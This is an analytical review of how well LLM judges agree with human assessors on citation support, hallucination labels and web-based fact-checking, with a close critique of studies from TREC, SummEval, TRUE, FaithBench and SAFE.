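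Raters who saw GPT-4o's labels agreed with it more on individual sentences but less on how the systems ranked, most likely because this condition had only 14 topics and about 93 judgements per system, which made the system averages noisier. Tau for whole systems depends heavily on the number of topics and how far apart the systems score, and a high value doesn't mean that the judge is accurate on individual sentences.

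A grader that ranks systems well may still estimate their error rates poorly. A company could probably rely on GPT-4o here to choose between two very different systems, but the citation failure rate was 18% by GPT-4o's grades and 35% by the raters'.

### Re-checking the disputes

To find out which labels were right, Thakur and colleagues randomly drew up to 15 disputed pairs from each topic, 537 in all. An independent human judge and Llama 3.1 405B, which was given the same prompt as GPT-4o, each labelled the pairs from scratch.

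| Second judge | Condition | Same label as GPT-4o | Same label as NIST rater | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with NIST rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent human | From scratch | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Independent human | Label in view | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | From scratch | not given | not given | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Label in view | not given | not given | 0.46 | −0.06 |

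The independent judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the raters, and Llama did so by an even wider margin. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative for this task.

The kappas come from a sample that excludes every pair on which GPT-4o and the NIST raters agreed, so they are less alarming for the raters than they look. GPT-4o and the raters have a kappa of about 0.33 over all the from-scratch pairs, but it would be about −0.40 on the disputed pairs alone, because they disagree on every one. Anyone who sides with one of them on a disputed pair disagrees with the other. If the independent judge had also labelled the undisputed pairs and accepted the shared label every time, the judge would have matched the NIST raters on about 70% of all pairs, despite a kappa of −0.03 on the disputed ones.

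The percentages are more informative, but they come from one lenient judge. The independent judge gave "full support" to half of the disputed pairs, while the raters had given "no support" to 47% of them. GPT-4o had the higher label in 70% of the from-scratch disputes, so a lenient judge would tend to agree with it regardless of which labels were more accurate. By the percentages in the confusion matrix, someone who marked every disputed pair "full support" without reading it would have matched GPT-4o on about 36% and the raters on about 24%. The independent judge matched GPT-4o on 51% and the raters on 31%, which is roughly the same ratio. This may reflect more accurate labels from GPT-4o, a shared preference for higher labels, or some of both. A second, stricter independent judge could have helped to separate these explanations.

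Llama's verdicts add little evidence, because models often make the same mistakes. Llama and GPT-4o each gave "partial support" to about half of the disputed pairs, which could be a tendency common to both models. Nobody re-checked the pairs on which GPT-4o and the raters agreed, so any errors that both made remain unmeasured.

### What each side got wrong

Both sides made mistakes in the examples that Thakur and colleagues examined. GPT-4o sometimes treated related terms as equivalent, such as police and security specialists. It could overlook the end of a sentence and give "full support" when the passage supported only the beginning. It also gave "partial support" to sentences that shared a theme with the passage but no claim. A similar weakness appears when models judge whether a passage is relevant to a search. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes a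 study by Alaofi and colleagues in which models seemed to accept irrelevant passages because the passages contained words from the query.

GPT-4o could also be too strict. One answer said that Taylor Swift's relationship at 20 with the 17-year-old Taylor Lautner was controversial because of the age difference. The cited article gave both ages and said the relationship was possibly illegal in many states. The human rater gave "full support", which Thakur and colleagues considered correct, but GPT-4o gave only "partial support".

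The raters' most common mistake was careless reading. For example, one sentence described Swift's romance with Joe Jonas as age-appropriate because both were 19. The passage gave both ages as 19 and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but the rater chose "no support". GPT-4o judged the support correctly.

Raters also occasionally gave "full support" when the passage contained nothing relevant. In one case, the sentence was about Swift dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup, and GPT-4o correctly answered "no support". Thakur and colleagues suspect these raters relied on what they already knew about the topic. If so, raters who know the subject well may be worse at checking citations, because a familiar claim feels supported even when the passage doesn't mention it.

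### Does a displayed label correct raters or anchor them?

Agreement was 16 percentage points higher when raters could see GPT-4o's label. Seeing the label may have led careless raters to look again and correct mistakes, or it may have anchored raters, pulling them towards the label whether or not it was right. The study can't separate the two effects, and because the conditions used different topics, part of the difference may come from easier material.

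Differences between the topics probably don't explain the whole increase in agreement, because GPT-4o's own labels were distributed similarly in both conditions, with 18% and 19% "no support" and 46% and 49% "full support". The increase was also largest for "partial support". When GPT-4o chose that label, raters agreed 33% of the time from scratch and 59% of the time with the label in view. Agreement rose from 66% to 76% for "full support" and from 76% to 84% for "no support". "Partial support" is the vaguest label, so anchoring should be strongest there, but it is also where raters might most welcome a sensible second opinion.

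Raters who could see GPT-4o's labels did not always accept them. They chose "no support" where GPT-4o had chosen "full support" on 6.3% of pairs, compared with 5.9% when raters worked from scratch. Thakur and colleagues infer that raters tended to follow GPT-4o except where it had clearly made a mistake. The independent judge still favoured GPT-4o by 52% to 37% on the remaining disagreements, hardly different from the from-scratch result given the sample size, whereas the judge should have sided mostly with the raters if they had overruled only clear mistakes. The re-check left out the pairs that would reveal anchoring, those where a rater accepted a wrong label, because they counted as agreements.

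An experiment on a different task shows how large anchoring can be. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowd workers to tag quotations from community conversations about COVID-19 with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Some groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4, and a control group saw none. Each group tagged the same 200 quotations, with five people per quotation. For tags chosen by at least three of the five, the overlap with GPT-4's tags was 40% in the control group and 81% to 87% in the groups that saw suggestions, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen.

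GPT-4 also scored higher when it was compared with people who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.79 against their tags and 0.47 against the control group's. The number of quotations tagged with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The workers were no faster with the suggestions but felt more confident.

Choosing themes is much more subjective than checking a citation, and crowd workers may be easier to sway than trained NIST raters, so the effect in TREC was probably smaller. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to evaluate GPT-4o against labels from raters who could see GPT-4o's answer.

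To avoid this problem, *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, shows annotators the model's labels only after they have made their own first judgement. The model's labels can still reveal omissions, such as an Italian sentence about vegetarian food that annotators had missed, and the original human labels remain available for comparison. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) reports that this sister track collected human labels with no LLM involved, specifically to avoid bias. Unlike a bare label, a stated reason also gives an expert something to audit.

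### The 2025 edition

TREC repeated the comparison a year later with longer questions and a different model. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report how NIST's raters and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored citation support on 17 topics. The model was again more lenient. No system scored lower with GPT-OSS than with the raters, and one system's precision was 0.41 with the raters and 0.68 with GPT-OSS. The rankings were again similar overall. Among the 20 systems with the highest human scores for weighted recall, the tau calculated from the published figures is about 0.72, close to the 2024 result for precision. Upadhyay and colleagues call the model a reliable surrogate for human raters at the level of whole systems, but note that scores for individual topics vary more.

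In a separate task in the same track, teams submitted automatic labels, from 0 to 4, for how relevant a document was to a question. The best entry matched NIST's labels on 34% of documents, with a kappa of 0.21. Two others matched on 32%, with a kappa of almost exactly zero. Despite this low agreement on individual documents, when the organisers used an ensemble of LLMs to score the retrieval systems, its ranking was close to the human one.

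### The debate about replacing assessors

Most of the debate about replacing human assessors concerns relevance, or whether a passage helps answer a query. Relevance is less well defined than citation support, but the objections to replacing assessors largely apply to citation support too.

The case for replacing human judges with models starts from Ellen Voorhees's 1998 finding that people disagree considerably about relevance, but that swapping one person's judgements for another's barely changes the ranking of systems. If disagreement between people has so little effect on the ranking, a model's disagreement with people might too. In 2024 a group that included organisers of the RAG track applied this reasoning to UMBRELA, an LLM-based tool for judging relevance. They found that the ranking it produced had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, and concluded that the tool could replace fully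 manual judgements.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-analysed the same data and disagreed. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so the two judges ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Accuracy matters most among the top systems, because researchers who claim an advance usually need to beat them. But only 27 queries had human judgements, and the top systems had similar scores, so part of the drop may be noise that would also appear between two groups of people, as Clarke and Dietz partly acknowledge. Agreement also depends on the measure used. For Brazilian Portuguese collections, *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites work in which LLM judgements reproduced the human ranking on three measures but not on precision and recall in the top ten results.

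A more serious objection is that systems can adapt to the automated judge. Clarke's team had entered a system in the 2024 track that was built to exploit automatic evaluation, using GPT-4o to grade passages and putting the highest-graded ones first. It came fifth under UMBRELA but 28th under human assessment. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team doing something similar by reordering all the systems' results with UMBRELA's labels. The reordering improved most systems by human standards, so teams would have reason to do it even without bad intent, but it made UMBRELA much less useful for evaluating systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA and between 0.68 and 0.72 with people. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five.

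The same thing could easily happen with citations. A developer could have GPT-4o check each citation before the answer goes out and delete the sentences it rejects. Users would probably benefit, but the remaining errors would mostly be ones GPT-4o misses, so a GPT-4o judge would score the system as nearly perfect. Dietz points out in a later paper that validating an LLM judge certifies it only for systems like those in the validation set, which didn't use such judges as components.

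Soboroff, a NIST researcher and co-author of the citation study, argues that any answer key has this problem, because whatever produced the key gets a perfect score by definition and a better system scores too low. This happened when Kim and colleagues used models' answers as the key. Human keys also impose a ceiling, but it is human performance, which the systems are meant to reach. With a model's key, a better model released the following year would look worse than the model that produced the key.

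This argument is weaker for citation support than for relevance. Judging whether a short passage supports a sentence leaves less room for legitimate disagreement, and people can re-check a disputed label fairly easily. Soboroff also allows an exception for models that have information the tested systems lack, such as human judgements on the same topics. Some newer evaluations use such models. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a judge for a TREC 2025 track on the trustworthiness of news, whose prompt includes examples that TREC's assessors had already labelled.

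The dispute has since become its own research programme. *TREC Auto Judge*, a proposal for a track on the judges themselves, points out that each TREC track picks its own LLM judge with little evidence that it is the best choice. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for comparing such judges on systems that cite their sources. The 2026 TREC Auto-Judge track asked teams to score every system in a track by 14 October, so that the organisers could compare the results with human assessment and look for weaknesses that a system could exploit.

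## Re-checking the human labels in hallucination benchmarks

Studies that compare an LLM judge with people usually treat the human labels as correct. Researchers who rechecked the labels in several well-known faithfulness benchmarks found that many were wrong. Other labels depended on the method used to combine several raters' verdicts.

### From several ratings to one label

SummEval and QAGS-C both consist of machine-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts score 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency with the article. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) paid crowd workers to judge whether the article supported each sentence of the 235 QAGS-C summaries, with three workers per sentence.

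Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) later included both sets in *TRUE*, a benchmark that reduces the ratings in 11 existing datasets to yes-or-no labels. A SummEval summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5. A QAGS-C summary counts as consistent if each of its sentences was accepted by at least two of the three workers. By these rules, 18.4% of the SummEval summaries and 51.9% of the QAGS-C summaries contain a hallucination.

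The rule for combining raters' votes can by itself make a label disagree with a competent judge. Suppose each of three raters rejects 5% of sound summaries and accepts 30% of faulty ones, and their mistakes are independent. If all three must approve a summary, 14% of the sound summaries are labeled "hallucinated" (1 − 0.95³), and only 3% of the faulty ones pass (0.3³). If two approvals are enough, fewer than 1% of the sound summaries fail, but 22% of the faulty ones pass. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore seem to miss hallucinations under the unanimous rule and to raise false alarms under the majority rule.

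Because workers vote on each sentence separately, a summary can also count as consistent when all three workers found an error in it. If each worker objects to a different sentence, every sentence passes by two votes to one. Wang and colleagues also told workers to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent, so a judge that checks only for unsupported information will disagree with some of those labels.

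The SummEval experts agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71 after a second round of scoring. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares each expert's consistency scores with the median of the other two and finds an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.749, the highest of the four qualities. Even so, a single 4 from one expert is enough to change a summary's label in *TRUE* from "consistent" to "hallucinated". The QAGS-C workers agreed less, with an alpha of 0.51.

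### Two models against the labels

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check every summary in both sets. Each model had to give a reason and quote the first unsupported words it found, or write "none". At least one model disagreed with the label on 41 of the QAGS-C summaries and 242 of the SummEval ones. Two adjudicators reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242. These counts reproduce the percentages in the paper:

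| Who disagreed with the label | QAGS-C disputes | Adjudicators agreed with the dissent | SummEval disputes | Adjudicators agreed with the dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 21 | 15 (71%) | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 12 | 1 (8%) | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8 | 6 (75%) | 27 | 20 (74%) |

When both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators usually sided with the models. When only one model disagreed, they usually sided with it if it was Gemini and with the label if it was GPT-5 Mini. Gemini may be the better judge, but the two models also disagreed with the label in mostly opposite directions. GPT-5 Mini was alone in disagreeing in 22 cases, and in 19 of them it had passed a summary that both the label and Gemini marked as hallucinated. Gemini was alone in 35 cases, and in 31 of them it had flagged a summary that both the label and GPT-5 Mini passed.

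The adjudicators chose "hallucinated" in all 20 QAGS-C disputes that involved only one model and in 31 of the 37 such disputes in SummEval, so the model that flagged more summaries was bound to do better. Marking every disputed QAGS-C summary as hallucinated without reading it would have matched the adjudicators 83% of the time, compared with 78% for Gemini and 44% for GPT-5 Mini. On SummEval, Gemini beat this strategy by 82% to 73%.

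The strict SummEval rule probably explains some of the disputes. If the first 100 are typical of all 242, both models rejected about 24% of the "hallucinated" labels in SummEval but only 6% of the "consistent" ones. In QAGS-C, they rejected 9% of each. We'd expect this pattern if one expert's minor reservation was often enough to fail a sound summary. The adjudicators seem to have agreed, since they cleared 21 of the 29 SummEval summaries that both models had passed despite a "hallucinated" label.

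### How the adjudicators decided

The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, an AI engineer and a research assistant, with no earlier experience of these datasets or of hallucination research. They applied their own definitions of hallucination. While deciding, they could see the original label, which had no explanation, alongside both models' verdicts, reasons and quotations.

Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' explanations may have influenced the adjudicators, and the effect may have been large. When both models quoted unsupported words from a summary that had passed, the adjudicators agreed with them in 43 of 44 cases. When both wrote "none" about a summary that had failed, the adjudicators agreed in only 27 of 40. A quotation makes a real error easy to confirm because the reader knows what to look for in the article, but it can also make a harmless paraphrase look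 suspicious. Asking the adjudicators to judge each summary before they saw the explanations would have shown how much the explanations influenced them.

The tie-breaking rule also favoured the models when they agreed with each other. The two adjudicators first worked separately and gave the same verdict on 88% of the QAGS-C disputes and 83% of the SummEval ones. They then discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, a vote among the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators decided the final label. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so the models outvoted the original label whenever both opposed it, but a model that opposed it alone always lost.

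Atasoy and colleagues don't report how many disputes went to a vote, but at most 5 on QAGS-C and 17 on SummEval could have. In the worst case, all of them did, and each was a win for two models that agreed with each other. Without those wins, the models would have won 10 of 21 disputes on QAGS-C (48%) instead of 15, and 38 of 63 on SummEval (60%) instead of 55. The vote could have substantially exaggerated the result, though most of these disputes were probably settled in discussion.

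Nobody re-checked the summaries on which the label and both models agreed, 194 in QAGS-C and 1,358 in SummEval. As in the FDA's example of two medical tests, any mistakes shared by the label and both models still count as correct answers. On QAGS-C, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% after adjudication, and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. GPT-5 Mini's gain amounts to ten summaries, so if ten of the 194 undisputed labels were also wrong, its accuracy would be back at 86.0%.

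The adjusted accuracies for SummEval are even less reliable. Atasoy and colleagues assumed that the 142 disputes they had not reviewed would turn out like the first 100, which were not a random sample. They estimated that both models and the corrected label would agree on 92.4% of summaries, but that GPT-5 Mini would be right on 91.0% and Gemini on 90.7%. These figures can't all be correct, because each model is right whenever all three agree, so neither accuracy can be below 92.4%. Applying the results of the 100 reviewed disputes to all 242 gives accuracies of about 95% and 97%.

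The study is still decent evidence that many of the disputed labels were wrong or at least debatable, since the adjudicators changed 22 of the 41 in QAGS-C and 78 of the 100 in SummEval. It is much weaker evidence of the two models' accuracy. Atasoy and colleagues also describe the QAGS-C raters as experts, but those raters were crowd workers, so the QAGS-C result doesn't show that the models outperformed experts.

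### Label errors elsewhere in TRUE

Honovich and colleagues had already noticed wrong labels when they built *TRUE*. They inspected 80 items where their three best automated graders all disagreed with the label, and found the label wrong in 35. It was also wrong in 27 of 100 items where only one or two of the graders disagreed with it, and in 10 of 100 items chosen at random. Checking items where several graders disagree with the label is therefore a good way to find wrong labels, but a benchmark can also contain many errors among its other items.

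Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, searched for label errors more systematically and confirmed them with a better procedure. They took 160 random items from each of four other datasets in *TRUE*. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, labelled every item using four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. Two of the researchers then re-labelled the items on which this combined verdict differed from the original label.

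| Dataset | Type of text | Labels disputed (of 160) | Labels found wrong | Share of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | 63 | 27 | 43% |
| BEGIN | Chatbot replies | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia text | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 36 | 10 | 28% |

Between 6% and 21% of the labels in each sample were wrong. MNBM's labels contained errors even though Maynez and colleagues used trained annotators and a majority vote. One of its articles describes police stopping a 15-year-old who was driving a tractor "as a taxi for his drunk mates". A model's summary had the boy driving a taxi "on a night taxi", but its original label was "consistent".

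Unlike the adjudicators in the study by Atasoy and colleagues, the two authors saw neither the original label nor the models' verdict, and the items came in random order. They first worked separately, with a kappa of 0.486, and discussing their differences raised it to 0.851. About 69% of the changes they made in discussion were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one of them spotted a problem that the other missed. So even careful readers who know the task overlook errors, and a second reader helps mainly by catching them.

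The models were right less often under these conditions, in 84 of 182 disputes (46%), although the figure rose above two-thirds when their combined confidence exceeded 95%. Atasoy and colleagues report 71% and 87%, but Nahum and colleagues also used older models and different datasets, so the blind review may not be the only reason for the difference. The work by Nahum and colleagues on SummEval doesn't show whether the blind review made the difference either, because they treated the experts' scores as correct and checked only the crowd workers' scores.

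Correcting the labels changed the models' scores and rankings. GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, and it moved from third to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on uncorrected labels from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth. It had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes, which counted as correct answers under the old labels.

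However, part of GPT-4's gain comes from how labels were selected for review. The experts reviewed only the labels that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had disagreed with, so corrections could only raise the accuracy of the two models' combined verdict, which went from 72% to 85%. Llama 3 and Mistral, which were not used to choose the items, also improved by more than 10% on AUROC, so the corrections probably removed real errors.

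Nahum and colleagues also paid ordinary crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 400 of the items, with three workers per item. They rejected nearly half of the submissions for reasons such as copied or meaningless explanations. Agreement among the remaining answers was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.074. Of the items that all three workers called consistent, 38% were "inconsistent" according to both the original and the corrected labels. Unanimous approval from three untrained workers is therefore not enough to establish that a text is faithful, although these workers had met only minimal requirements and the few who labelled many items did better.

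### What wrong labels do to detector scores

To measure the effect of bad labels directly, researchers need a benchmark with good labels that they can deliberately corrupt. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a benchmark, TRIVIA+. It contains 3,224 answers by three models to questions about supplied documents, some of them very long. A team of 18 trained annotators labelled each answer sentence by sentence and counted the whole answer as unfaithful if any sentence was unsupported. One answer about the Battle of Gettysburg was labelled unfaithful because it mentions "over 50,000 casualties", a figure that is missing from the source.

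Even at the end of training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected two to six labels per item and dropped the weakest annotators partway through. Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, so the final labels are surely imperfect, but they are much better than one person's.

The researchers then made four less accurate versions of these labels. In the first, all labels came from an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was wrong about a quarter of the time. The other three each had 15% wrong labels. One used the dissenting labels of a few randomly chosen annotators, another used dissenting labels from the whole team, and the last flipped labels at random. The table gives the F1 scores of three detectors on each version. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between several answers to the same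 question. The few-shot judge is the same Claude judge with three worked examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned detector is a small Mistral model trained on the human labels.

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Few-shot judge | Fine-tuned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, after the full process | 0.675 | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| Claude judge | 0.763 | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| A few annotators' dissenting labels | 0.678 | 0.682 | 0.664 |
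| Dissenting labels from the whole team | 0.644 | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.613 | 0.620 |

The few-shot judge seems close to perfect when scored against labels from the Claude judge, but this only shows that two versions of one model agree. They share most of their mistakes, and the labels count those shared mistakes as correct. SelfCheckGPT, which also used Claude here, gained less from these labels, and the fine-tuned Mistral model gained least. Labels from an LLM can therefore exaggerate both how good that LLM is at detecting hallucinations and how much better it is than other detectors.

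Human labeling errors did less damage than random label flips. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators mostly err on difficult items, which the detectors often get wrong too, so some of the mistakes offset each other. Random flips mostly affect easy items that a detector had got right. If so, adding random noise to a benchmark is a poor way to estimate the effect of careless annotators.

Bad labels in the training data had less effect. They lowered the fine-tuned detector's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, and barely affected the few-shot judge because it saw only three examples. The paper's introduction identifies systematic errors as the kind that significantly hinders detection, but its results section reports no significant difference between systematic and random errors in the training labels.

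### Summaries that divide the detectors

If graders' disagreements point to difficult items, researchers can build a benchmark from those items. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) started with ten models' summaries of the same short passages, each already checked by five automated detectors. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The researchers kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, and removed some with garbled text or too much sports jargon. That left 660 summaries of 66 passages.

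Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported words in each summary. They labeled these words "unwanted", "benign" if they were true or sensible enough for a reader to welcome, or "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about whether they were a hallucination. Each summary as a whole received the worst label given to any part of it.

The specialists disagreed a lot in the first round, when they worked alone, with Krippendorff's alpha as low as 0. Agreement rose sharply after they discussed their differences, reaching 0.748 for summaries that were either clean or clearly faulty, but only 0.58 with "questionable" as a separate category. Bao and colleagues had encouraged annotators to keep their labels if they were confident, so the remaining disagreement is probably mostly about where to draw the line between categories.

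The detectors did little better than chance. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose summaries on which detectors disagreed. When five detectors split three to two, their average accuracy on that summary is 60% if the majority is right and 40% if it is wrong. A FaithBench score therefore measures how a detector handles contested cases, and its accuracy on ordinary summaries should be considerably higher.

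### Labelled examples from the same article

FaithBench has ten labelled summaries of every article, so the labels on some can help a judge assess the others. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called FaithJudge. To assess a summary, an LLM judge receives the article and the nine other summaries of it, in which annotators have marked and classified the hallucinations. The judge doesn't receive the annotations for the summary it is assessing.

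Adding examples raised the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, used as the judge at its high reasoning setting, from 68.8% to 84.0% on clear cases, and from 65.2% to 77.6% when benign and questionable additions also counted as hallucinations. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5% on the clear cases. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored about 61% with or without examples, so a judge apparently needs to be fairly capable to benefit from them.

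More examples mainly helped the judge find hallucinations it would otherwise have missed, and false alarms increased only slightly. Different models often make errors about the same part of an article, particularly in FaithBench, where some passages deliberately mix facts about two people in the same profession. An annotator's note on one summary can therefore show the judge where to look in the next. The examples also show the judge how strict the annotators were. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, and matching the annotators' strictness would raise agreement with them even where they were wrong. Tamber and colleagues noticed some erroneous annotations in FaithBench.

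The gains were smaller on RAGTruth, an earlier and less contested set of human-labelled answers and summaries that had not been filtered for disagreement between detectors. The examples raised balanced accuracy from 80.3% to 84.9% for summaries and from 81.6% to 85.4% for question answering. The largest of these gains, from 75.1% to 85.1%, was for descriptions of businesses generated from structured data.

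FaithJudge also ranked the ten models in FaithBench more like the annotators did, reversing six of the 45 possible pairs, compared with 16 for the small detection model behind Vectara's hallucination leaderboard. Vectara, where most of the researchers worked, now uses FaithJudge for a second leaderboard, on which new models summarise the same articles. People need to label each article's first summaries only once, and the judge can then use those labels for every later model. The method works only on articles that already have labelled summaries, which rules it out for most everyday use.

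Even with nine labelled examples, the judge missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations, a recall of 81%, and flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones. Tamber and colleagues found that it tended to undercount hallucinations, most visibly for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, which were among the models that hallucinated most. A leaderboard that relies on this judge would probably make the weakest models look better than they are.

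## Web-searching graders compared with human fact-checkers

Most chatbot answers come with neither a source document nor a reference answer, so an automated grader has to find its own evidence. It usually splits the answer into short claims and looks each one up on the web. Google DeepMind in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 both reported that such a grader was right more often than people when the two disagreed. But in Google DeepMind's comparison, the grader could search the whole web, while the people could use only Wikipedia.

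### From an answer to a score

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scoring method. It breaks an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculates the share of these that a chosen source supports. Whole sentences are too coarse to score this way because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

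The best-known grader that adds web search is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). According to *FactBench* (2024), SAFE splits answers in the same way as FActScore but checks the claims with Google Search. The short biography below is adapted from one in a study by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, with a false last sentence added:

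> Jonathan Haagensen is a Brazilian actor and musician. He played Cabeleira in *City of God* (2002), directed by Fernando Meirelles. The film received four Academy Award nominations and won two.

A language model first splits the text into claims, then rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, because no one can look up a claim like "It won two" without knowing what "it" refers to.

| Self-contained claim | Correct verdict |
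|---|---|
| Jonathan Haagensen is Brazilian | Supported |
| Jonathan Haagensen is an actor | Supported |
| Jonathan Haagensen is a musician | Supported |
| Jonathan Haagensen played Cabeleira in *City of God* | Supported |
| *City of God* came out in 2002 | Supported |
| Fernando Meirelles directed *City of God* | Supported |
| *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations | Supported |
| *City of God* won two Academy Awards | Not supported |

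Next, SAFE discards any claim it considers irrelevant to the user's question. For each remaining claim, the model writes a search query and reads the results, five times by default, and then decides whether the results support the claim. With the correct verdicts, this biography scores 7 out of 8, or 87.5%.

A mistake at any step changes the score. When Zhao and colleagues ran SAFE on the claim about four nominations, it wrongly rejected the claim because its searches kept returning the same snippet, which mentioned an Oscar nomination but not how many there were. That error alone would lower the score here to 75%. A mistake in the relevance check could raise the score instead. If SAFE classed facts about the film as irrelevant to a biography of the actor, it would drop the last four claims, and the answer would score 100% despite its false ending.

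The score also gives every claim equal weight and ignores omissions. A model can raise its score by adding obvious facts or leaving out uncertain claims.

### FActScore's human labels

SAFE's comparison with people reused labels that Min and colleagues had collected for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI wrote the biographies. InstructGPT proposed a list of atomic facts for each biography, and annotators revised it. A second group of annotators then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant, using only the English Wikipedia. The annotation cost about $4 per biography.

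The three systems scored 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5%. Irrelevant facts counted against a system even if they were true. According to the published percentages, about 12% of PerplexityAI's facts lacked support and another 16% were irrelevant, often because it had copied unrelated search results.

Min and colleagues also built automated graders that checked the facts against Wikipedia, and reported that these could estimate a system's score with an error below 2%. But every grader was off by at least 6.8 percentage points on one of the three systems, so choosing the right one for a new system would take human labels.

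The version that judged individual facts best didn't always give the most accurate overall score. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a grader based on LLaMA, a small open model, but most of its mistakes were marking unsupported facts as supported. The LLaMA-based grader made mistakes in both directions, which partly cancelled out, as also happened with citations in the TREC track.

### Was SAFE "superhuman"?

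The Decoder reports that SAFE and the human annotators gave the same label to 72% of 16,011 facts. Wei and colleagues then relabelled 100 of the disputed facts, with access to Google Search. They found that SAFE was right on 76, the annotators were right on 19, and neither was right on the other five. SAFE ran on GPT-3.5 and cost $0.19 per answer, about a twentieth of the human cost. Wei and colleagues concluded that LLM agents could be "superhuman" raters.

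In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". That description is partly unfair to the annotators. Min and colleagues hired freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills, gave them a two-hour qualification test and paid them $15 to $25 an hour. They were better prepared than typical crowd workers, but the test doesn't make them equivalent to a newspaper's professional fact-checkers.

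The difference in evidence is a bigger problem. An annotator who found nothing in Wikipedia was supposed to label the fact "not supported", even if it was true. SAFE and the researchers who settled the disputes could find support for it elsewhere on the web. SAFE won those disputes because it could search more sources, even though the annotator had followed the instructions correctly.

Min and colleagues give examples of how this could happen. They inspected 30 facts from PerplexityAI that annotators had labelled "not supported". About seven got that label because the relevant Wikipedia pages didn't mention them, such as a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. Annotators mislabelled another three, typically because the information wasn't on the person's own page. One of these was a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which Wikipedia mentions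 only on the newspaper's page.

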